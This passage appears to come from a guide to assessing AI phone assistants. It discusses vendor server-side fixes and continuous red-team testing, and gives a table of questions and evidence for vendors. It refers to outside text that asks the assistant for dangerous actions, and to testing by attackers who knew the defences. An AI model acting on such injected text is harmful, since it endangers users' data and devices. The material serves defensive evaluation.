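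Vendors can repair some weaknesses on their own servers, as Google did after SafeBreach's report. A server-side fix reaches every phone without an update, but the assistant can change while its version number stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Google turns the weaknesses its own red team finds into automated tests that run continuously, and pays outside researchers who report others. A vendor should rerun the household's tests after every change to the model, its tools or its filters, and tell users when a result gets worse.

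### Questions for a vendor

A reviewer can judge much of this without seeing the assistant's code, by asking for evidence along with each answer.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What can start a run, and which tools does each kind of run receive? | A full list of triggers and tools, with the log of a run that a message started |
| What happens when outside text asks for a dangerous action? | Results for each text source, trigger and phone state, with the number of trials |
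| Have attackers who knew about the defences tested them? | An independent report giving success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts |
| How much ordinary work can the assistant do with its protections on? | Task success with and without the protections, on the same tasks |
| What does the user see before approving an action? | A recorded tool call beside the request that the user saw |
| Can the user find out why something happened last week? | A sample log entry showing the trigger, text sources and approval |
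| What remains after the user revokes access? | A demonstration during a run, followed by a list of surviving logins, memories and schedules |
| How will users learn that an update has changed the assistant's behaviour? | A dated list of server-side changes, with test results before and after each one |
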